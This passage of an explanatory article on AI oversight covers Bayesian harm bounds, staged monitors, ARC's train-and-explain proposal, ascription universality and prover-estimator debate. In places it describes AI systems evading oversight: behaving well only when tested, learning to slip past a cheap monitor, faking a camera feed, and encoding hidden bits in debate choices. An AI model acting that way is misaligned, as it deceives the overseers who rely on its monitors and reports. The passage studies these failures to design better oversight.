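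But the overseer has to test hypotheses on real decisions. Another hypothesis may recommend allowing this program every time and predict a reward of 1. To keep rejecting that hypothesis, the overseer must test it forever, though it can do so less and less often, and each test produces a forbidden output. This may be acceptable if each failure does limited harm, but not if one failure could be catastrophic. The theory also assumes that the overseer learns its reward after every choice, so undetected harm would count as success.

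### Acting on the worst plausible case

An overseer that acts on a single credence may be relying on an arbitrary prior. For example, after a million clean runs, people might plan to use the 40-bit program on another million random inputs. The expected loss then depends on which of the three priors from the section on sampling the overseer uses. If every K is equally likely at first, the chance of a failure is about one half and the expected loss is 500. With either of the other priors, the expected loss is about 0.0005. A cautious overseer might act on the highest of the three expected losses and block the program.

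*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) derives a cautious bound for a reasoner whose list of theories includes the true one. The reasoner gives each theory a prior credence and updates these credences with Bayes' rule. With probability at least 1 − δ, its credence in the true theory never falls below δ times its prior credence in that theory. The proof uses the same mathematics as the betting argument for confidence sequences. One divided by the credence in the true theory behaves like the balance of a bettor who has no advantage, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of more than 1/δ is at most δ.

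The reasoner can therefore choose a cut-off α below δ times the true theory's prior and discard theories whose credence is below α. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the true theory always remains, and

probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any remaining theory.

Suppose the overseer considers three theories of a program and sees 10,000 clean test runs.

| Theory | Credence before | Credence after |
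|---|---|---|
| It never fails | 0.9 | 0.9989 |
| It fails on 1 input in 1,000 | 0.099 | 0.000005 |
| It passes every test and always fails in real use | 0.001 | 0.0011 |

The probability of harm in the next real use is about 0.0011, so the expected loss is 1.1 and an overseer that acts on its credence allows the program. For a 95% guarantee that holds even if the program fails in real use, the overseer must set α below 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. It can then discard the theory that the program fails on 1 input in 1,000, but not the theory that it always fails in real use. The bound on the probability of harm is therefore 1, and the overseer blocks the program.

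More tests of the same kind won't change this, because a program that never fails and one that fails only in real use both pass them all. The overseer needs different evidence, such as a code analysis showing that the program can't detect when it is being tested.

Whether such caution is worthwhile depends on how much the overseer trusts its credences. If it judged a thousand such programs and its credences were right, allowing them all would lead to an expected loss of about 1,100, while blocking them all would lead to a loss of 10,000. Blocking is better only if the chance of harm is more than nine times as high as the overseer thinks.

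The theorem doesn't fully apply to logical uncertainty. It assumes that the reasoner can update its credences exactly and work out what each theory predicts. It also treats the observations as random draws from the true theory. But an overseer with the source code already has enough information to rule out every false theory of what the program does, and if it could update exactly, it would have ruled them out before the first test. The bound is therefore better suited to uncertainty about the outside world, or to a program that the overseer can only test from the outside.

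### A cheap monitor before a costly one

A deployed AI system may take millions of actions, and the overseer may have to judge each one. If reviewing every action with another frontier model takes a lot of computing power, a monitor that uses less can choose which actions need that review.

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, with the harm still at 1,000 and the loss from blocking still at 10. A monitor that needs little compute adds a loss of 0.005 per action, catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The compute-heavy check is the same as before, adding a loss of 2, catching 80% and wrongly flagging 5%.

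| Policy | Expected loss per action |
|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0.100 |
| Run the costly check on everything and block what it flags | 2.521 |
| Run the cheap monitor and block what it flags | 0.116 |
| Run the costly check only on what the cheap monitor flags | 0.059 |

Neither monitor is worth running alone, but together they reduce the expected loss by about 40%. A flag from the low-compute monitor raises the credence that an action is harmful from 0.01% to 0.9%, which is within the range where the high-compute monitor is worth running. This is another case in which looking only one step ahead would mislead the overseer, because the low-compute monitor is useful only if the high-compute one can follow it.

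Chu and colleagues measured how much computation it can take to check everything. One of their rules used a second model to grade each step of the first model's reasoning. When they counted the computation used for grading, this rule scored between 25% and 48% below giving every problem equal turns, depending on the model and on how they measured computation.

A shortage of reviewers also affects the best threshold. In the example, the cheap monitor flags about 10,000 of every million actions. If reviewers can do only 2,000 costly checks, the overseer should use them where they will reduce the expected loss most. It then has to allow the other flagged actions, since their average credence of 0.9% is just below the 1% threshold for blocking. Each extra check would lower the expected loss by about 4.6 after subtracting its cost of 2. The overseer would therefore do better to add checks than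 to raise the cheap monitor's threshold until reviewers could check every flagged action.

The figures for the two monitors assume that their mistakes are unrelated and that the monitored system doesn't adapt to them. Even under these assumptions, the two stages together catch only 72% of harmful actions, compared with 80% for the high-compute monitor alone. If the system learned to make its harmful actions look ordinary to the low-compute monitor, they would never reach the high-compute one. The expected loss would then rise to about 0.13 per action, which is more than with no monitors.

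## Trained programs and programs stronger than the overseer

An estimate can be right about nearly every program of a given kind and still be badly wrong about the one people use. Developers search or train until they find a program that performs well, rather than picking one at random, and the estimate may leave out whatever makes that program perform well.

Suppose a code generator produces programs for controlling the valve, and one in a million of them opens it early to save time. A credence of 0.000001 that a program from this generator has the fault is calibrated. Now suppose a developer generates a million programs and keeps the fastest, and faulty programs are always faster than the others. The developer will keep a faulty program if the million include at least one, which has a probability of 63%. An overseer that knows about the search should therefore start with a credence of 0.63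 that the chosen program is faulty.

A search can also select a program that is merely lucky. Suppose a program's output depends on ten of its input bits, and each of their 1,024 combinations gives a 0 or a 1 with no visible pattern. A structural estimate of the share of 1s would be 50%, which is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points for a random program of this kind. But if a developer tries a million such programs and keeps the one with the most 1s, around 57.6% of its outputs will be 1s. The extra 7.6 points come from the search, and no feature of the program explains them.

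Training a neural network is a more gradual kind of selection, in which each step changes the weights to improve results on some data. Hilton explains why this breaks cumulant propagation, the method that estimates a random network's average output from its weights. The method starts from a bell curve and tracks the simplest departures from it, but in a trained network more complicated departures can matter much more.

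For example, suppose a network has ten internal signals, each +1 or −1, and training has made their product always +1. Any nine of them can still behave like independent coin tosses, so a method that compares at most nine at a time will find no relation. If the program opens the valve when the product is +1, this method estimates a 50% failure rate, but the program fails on every input.

### What no efficient overseer can read from code

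An adversary can do worse than training by designing a program to defeat the overseer's analysis. Most cryptographers believe that a technique called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, according to the Alignment Research Center. It rewrites a program so that the outputs stay the same but the code no longer shows how the program works. More precisely, if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no polynomial-time observer can tell which of them a rewritten version came from. (The Center describes a stronger property, that the observer learns nothing except the program's outputs. Cryptographers proved in 2001 that no technique can achieve this for every program.)

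Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient overseer can distinguish certain programs that never give a forbidden output from others that give one on a single input, even with the complete code. In such cases, reading the code does not change the overseer's credence about question A, as in Kosoy and Appel's example of the hidden bit.

These results apply when there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Forty-bit inputs are too short, since someone with enough computers could test every one. With 128-bit inputs, an overseer that makes a million runs an hour would need about 4 × 10^28 years to test them all. The results don't show that ordinary training produces such programs. But an overseer that receives finished code from somebody it doesn't trust can't rule them out, and the Center accepts that its usual analysis would be hopeless against weights that an adversary had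 rewritten in this way.

### Building the explanation during training

The Center's answer is to use an algorithm that follows the training run and records each piece of structure as it enters the weights. The algorithm then doesn't have to recover that structure from the finished weights, just as someone who saw a program's original code doesn't have to recover it from a rewritten version.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* turns this idea into a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, the conjecture that estimates from a network's structure can be as accurate as sampling. Let T be a training algorithm. It takes a string s of random bits, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data, and returns the trained weights T(s). An explaining algorithm E takes the same string and returns an explanation E(s). The conjecture is that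 every network design has an estimator G such that every T has an E with

time taken by E ≤ constant × time taken by T.

G receives the trained weights and the explanation. It has to meet the same conditions as in the original principle, except that its squared error is averaged over the random strings s as well as the contexts c.

Because E has the string s, it can retrace everything T did. If T generated a million valve programs and kept the fastest, E can detect this, and it can examine any code that T later rewrote. If E takes exactly as long as T, the explanation doubles the computation needed for training. The Center calls this an "alignment tax" of 100%, meaning the extra resources needed to make a system safe, and considers it well worth accepting to avoid a catastrophe.

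The accuracy guarantee covers only the average over training runs, so G's estimates can still be badly wrong for rare runs. Suppose training nearly always produces programs that fail on 1% of inputs, and G may use as much computation as 1,000 runs of the program. The guarantee then permits an average squared error of about 0.00001. If one training run in a million produces a program that always fails, and G estimates its failure rate as zero, this adds only 0.000001 to the average.

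Wu and colleagues make the bolder conjecture that, given a network's training history, a mechanistic method can match any way of estimating its behaviour, not only sampling. If they are right, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess network beats another by analysing the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play.

### Why nobody has to check the explanation

G doesn't test whether an explanation is true, because sometimes no short proof is available. In the example with 1,024 combinations, E can detect that T kept the most extreme of a million candidates, so it can advise G to estimate about 57.6% instead of 50%. The excess is due to luck, so the finished program contains no compact evidence for it, and G has to rely on E's advice.

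The Center considered requiring explanations that G can verify, in which case it would multiply G's allowed time by the length of the weights. For a program with 100,000 bits of code, G could take 100,000 times as long, which the Center doesn't expect to be practical. It also regards checking as unnecessary because, under the conjecture, G is already accurate on average when it uses what E produces.

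That argument works only if the overseer runs E itself or trusts whoever did. A developer who wanted to hide something could supply a false explanation, and G would use it. The proposal therefore requires access to the training run, which many overseers don't have.

### Objections and the replies of 2026

The Alignment Research Center has directed readers to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former researcher there, about obstacles to its plan. Matolcsi mainly worries that some of a network's behaviour has no explanation inside the network. For example, the language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of recent history, and an explanation can only treat this pairing as a brute fact about the training text. But the explanation might then also treat "the model behaves well when tested" as a brute fact, and so fail to reveal a model that behaves well only because it recognises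 tests.

In 2026 the Center replied that it no longer accepts brute facts about computation, such as "a queen is worth nine pawns", which it had once been willing to accept without explanation. It now aims to explain everything that happens in a closed system such as a chess program, and to use data only to learn facts about the outside world. It also prefers simple facts, such as "Obama follows Barack", which a handful of a model's parameters can represent. The claim "this model always behaves well", however, is about as complicated as the model itself.

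The Center's 2026 account of its research gives a reason to trust samples of data but not samples of a model's behaviour. Training optimises a model to look good to people and may teach it to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature to fool anyone. This argument is reasonable for most data, but less so when an attacker can write some of it.

Matolcsi also doubted that a search for explanations would use its computing power well. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search that favors deeper explanations could use up its computing power rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never explain the model's plans. The Center replies that it no longer looks for explanations of selected facts. A network with a trillion parameters would get one explanation of roughly that length, covering all the structure the network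 has learned. G would work out details with no structure later, when it has more time.

A further difficulty is that AI systems act through other agents and tools. People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that competent staff have the job of stocking them. A similar explanation for an AI that guards a diamond might be "a competent system has the task of keeping the diamond visible on camera". This explanation fits both an honest guard and one that feeds the camera a fake picture. The Center plans to learn a model of the AI's surroundings from data, and concedes that its methods wouldn't guarantee the safety of other AI systems that the AI builds.

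Companies often build new products on a model they trained earlier, when nobody was recording an explanation. Matolcsi thought this practical problem could make the plan unworkable unless the company agreed to train a new model from scratch.

The replies make the proposal easier to test, because researchers can try it on closed computations without first settling what counts as a brute fact. They also make it more ambitious, as the Center acknowledges. Matolcsi put the full plan's chance of success at about zero. In *Returning to ARC*, written when he became the Center's executive director, Christiano (2026) puts the chance of achieving the Center's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

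### How little anyone can explain so far

Christiano divides the plan into two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, as training does, for instance. Christiano gives this less than even odds.

In the discussion under the post, Christiano acknowledges that the Center can't yet explain even the simplest trained networks. He says it would be "a huge milestone" to explain the networks in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny models trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. One of the models has only 432 parameters.

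The Center has made the most progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer. Cumulant propagation fails here because training can make the complicated cumulants larger than the simple ones. Instead, the Center approximates the last neuron's total with a polynomial in the inputs. The explanation supplies tables of the polynomial's coefficients, which E can learn during training. G then has to sum an infinite series of combinations of these tables to find the average output. In 2025 the Center had a brute-force method for extremely wide hidden layers and was still looking for an efficient method for narrower ones.

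For deeper networks, Hilton suggests that the explanation could describe an unusual distribution of weights from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. An estimator designed for random networks might then work on the trained network too. The description can be very short. For example, the weights of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, are fully determined by the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. But using that description means repeating the training, so the Center imagines a series of descriptions, each longer than the last but faster to use.

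According to its own account of the research, the Center has no complete list of kinds of structure and no settled way to write them down, and it does not fully understand any non-trivial example. It has spent very little time on real-world data. The account's author thinks the most neglected question is what behaviour to train for once the estimates work. A related plan, to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold because nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture.

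### Knowing what the program knows

An overseer might not need a full explanation if it knew everything relevant that the program knew. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano tries to define this condition and calls it ascription universality.

The definition starts by treating computations as if they had beliefs. If a program outputs 1 when given 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number were composite, one can say that the program "knows" that 113,327 is prime. Similarly, one might infer from a chess program's moves that it "believes" a certain line of play wins for Black. These descriptions don't require a program to have a mind or to store the claims as sentences.

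To compare the overseer's beliefs with the program's, Christiano brings in the point of view of an outsider, such as the person who has to decide whether to rely on the overseer. Let O(X) be the overseer's estimate of some quantity X, and let E stand for the outsider's expectation. The overseer's beliefs dominate the program's if

E[X | Φ] = E[O(X) | Φ]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitable fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs.

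Suppose X is 1 if the valve will open tomorrow and 0 if it won't. The overseer's estimate of X is 0.02, but the program schedules its other tasks as if the chance were 0.9. Let Φ be the fact that the two estimates are close to these numbers. If the overseer dominates the program, an outsider who learns Φ will still expect X to be about 0.02. An outsider who would move towards 0.9 must think the program's estimate reflects something the overseer has missed.

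A question-answering system is ascription universal if, for every computation, it dominates the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to that computation. No system of fixed size could do this, so the definition lets the overseer's resources grow with the complexity of the program. Christiano hopes that the overseer would need to be only slightly more powerful than the program. The definition doesn't allow the fact Φ to depend on a sharp threshold, which avoids paradoxes like the one about the program that reads its overseer's credence.

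The definition requires only that the outsider trusts the overseer more, because a program can always be right by luck. If 1,048,576 programs each guess a different 20-bit password, one of them will be right, and no overseer could have known which. But if a developer tests the guesses and keeps the successful program, luck no longer explains why the developer has the password. Christiano solves this by applying the definition to the whole process, including the search. The overseer then has to know what the search found, much as E has to follow the training run.

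The word "reasonable" is the vaguest part of the definition. A sufficiently contrived translation could turn the ticking of a clock into the digits of pi. Christiano wants to exclude methods in which the translation does the difficult computation, but he gives examples instead of a rule.

The result also depends on who the outsider is. An overseer has to know every fact the outsider knows, so a system that is universal from one person's point of view may not be universal from another's. Christiano calls the definition preliminary and hopes for one without this dependence.

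Some programs would be hard to dominate even with a better definition. For example, a search might find a program that predicts share prices by filling in a huge table of numbers according to a strange rule. If its predictions are good, the table probably contains true information about the economy, but the overseer would have to work out what each row stands for. Christiano worries more about computations that "just work" in this way than about AI systems that design other AI systems by reasoning that an overseer could follow.

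### Getting help from a stronger system

One of Christiano's candidates for a universal overseer is a person who judges a debate between two powerful AI systems. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. One system makes a claim and the other looks for a flaw in it. They break the claim into smaller and smaller parts until the judge can settle one of them directly. For example, a dispute about a large software change might narrow to which version of a library the company uses.

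Debate can fail when a dishonest debater divides a false claim into parts that nobody can check. Suppose the claim is that a large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number is composite, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor of the number. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which to challenge. Whichever range it picks, the dishonest debater can divide that range in the same way.

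*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the roles in debate. The prover breaks the claim into parts, and the estimator only has to assign a probability to each. The prover then chooses a part to pursue and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.

Suppose exactly one of the ten claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and bets that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average it gains nothing, even though the estimator hasn't found the false claim.

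### One round, with numbers

Suppose a valve has three working interlocks, any two of which are enough to keep it shut. The prover claims the valve is safe, but a dishonest estimator gives the claim a probability of only 60%.

The debate then goes as follows:

1. The prover bets that 60% is too low.
2. It divides the claim into three parts, one for each interlock working, and gives the rule that the valve is safe if at least two of them are true.
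3. The estimator gives probabilities for all eight combinations of true and false. Suppose it treats the interlocks as independent and gives each a 90% chance of working.
4. The judge draws one combination at random using these probabilities and applies the rule. The rule comes out true 97.2% of the time, so the prover's bet gains 0.972 − 0.6 = 0.372 on average, before scaling.
5. The prover picks one interlock and bets that 90% is too low. The judge inspects it and finds that it works, which gives the prover another 0.1.

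The prover also receives an initial reward that depends on how closely the estimator's first probability agrees with the prover's claim. Later rounds count for more than earlier ones. In this debate, the scaling factors are 4/9 for the initial reward, 2/3 for the round with the three parts, and 1 for the judge's inspection.

| Estimator's probabilities | Initial reward | Three parts | Inspection | Prover's total |
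|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for everything | 0.444 | 0 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 60%, then 90% for each interlock | 0.267 | 0.248 | 0.100 | 0.615 |
| 60%, then 73.3% for each interlock | 0.267 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.533 |

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, so it does best by being honest. In the last row, it avoids contradicting its original 60% by assuming that interlocks fail in pairs, but it then loses more from the inspection.

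### The theorem and its stability condition

The scaling factors come from a stability condition that the method depends on. A division of a claim into parts is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. With three interlocks, at least two of which must fail before the valve is unsafe, ρ is 3/2. If the valve needed all three to work to be safe, ρ would be 3.

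For a claim that depends on 100 modules all being correct, ρ is 100. The consistency rules allow a dishonest estimator to assign zero probability to the whole program being correct while giving each module only a small probability of being wrong.

Suppose a debate has d levels of division, with at most q parts at each. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results:

- An honest prover can win. Suppose it can answer every question that might come up and its divisions are ρ-stable, each for all but a fraction γ of the claims. Then for all but a fraction 2γ, it can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is.
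- A dishonest prover can't do as well. For any prover, there is an estimator that limits its average payoff to (fraction of claims it answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η is as small as one likes. The size of this estimator, counted in steps that may each consult the prover's own strategy, is proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question.

The limit on dishonest provers doesn't require stability. If a prover's argument is unstable, the method may reject a true claim, but it doesn't reward the prover for false claims. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem because it defined stability by conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects this.

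The judge does little computation. In each round, it makes one random draw and applies a simple rule to at most q answers. At the end, it settles one basic question. The prover must supply the evidence for that question without seeing the rest of the debate, so that it can't adapt the evidence to the argument.

The estimator needs much more computation. With three parts at each of five levels, ρ = 3/2 and a 40-bit question, limiting wrong answers to 5% requires an estimator that runs for about 2 × 10^12 steps, up to a constant factor. With ten parts and the same ρ, the figure is about seven million times larger. The proof shows only that such an estimator exists. Its construction requires the correct answers, so developers would have to rely on training to find one.

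Dividing question A in the obvious way saves no work. The prover could claim that the 40-bit program is safe on both halves of its inputs, then divide one half again, and so on for 40 levels. Both parts have to be true each time, so ρ is 2 and the honest prover's payoff is 1/2^41, or about 5 × 10^-13. A developer would need to run roughly as many debates as there are inputs before the debaters learned anything from the rewards. Debate needs arguments with some redundancy, such as several safeguards that can each make up for another's failure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for arguments in which every step must hold.

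The results also hold only on average. They show that training should push the prover towards correct answers, but winning one debate doesn't prove that the prover's claim is true.

### Tests and criticism

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to later work. They recommend giving the two debaters different jobs, asking for explicit probabilities, and updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. Earlier experiments with simpler forms of debate between language models gave some evidence that debate helps a judge answer more accurately.

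An honest prover may still have aims of its own. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can follow the rules and tell the truth while using the transcript to pass on information it shouldn't disclose. Suppose a prover can choose among 1,024 equally good ways to divide a claim. Its choice can carry ten bits to anyone who knows the code, so a hundred debates could carry a thousand bits. Every statement could be true, and the judge would have no reason to lower the prover's score. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also list information hidden in the parts of an argument and systematic errors by the human judge as unsolved problems.
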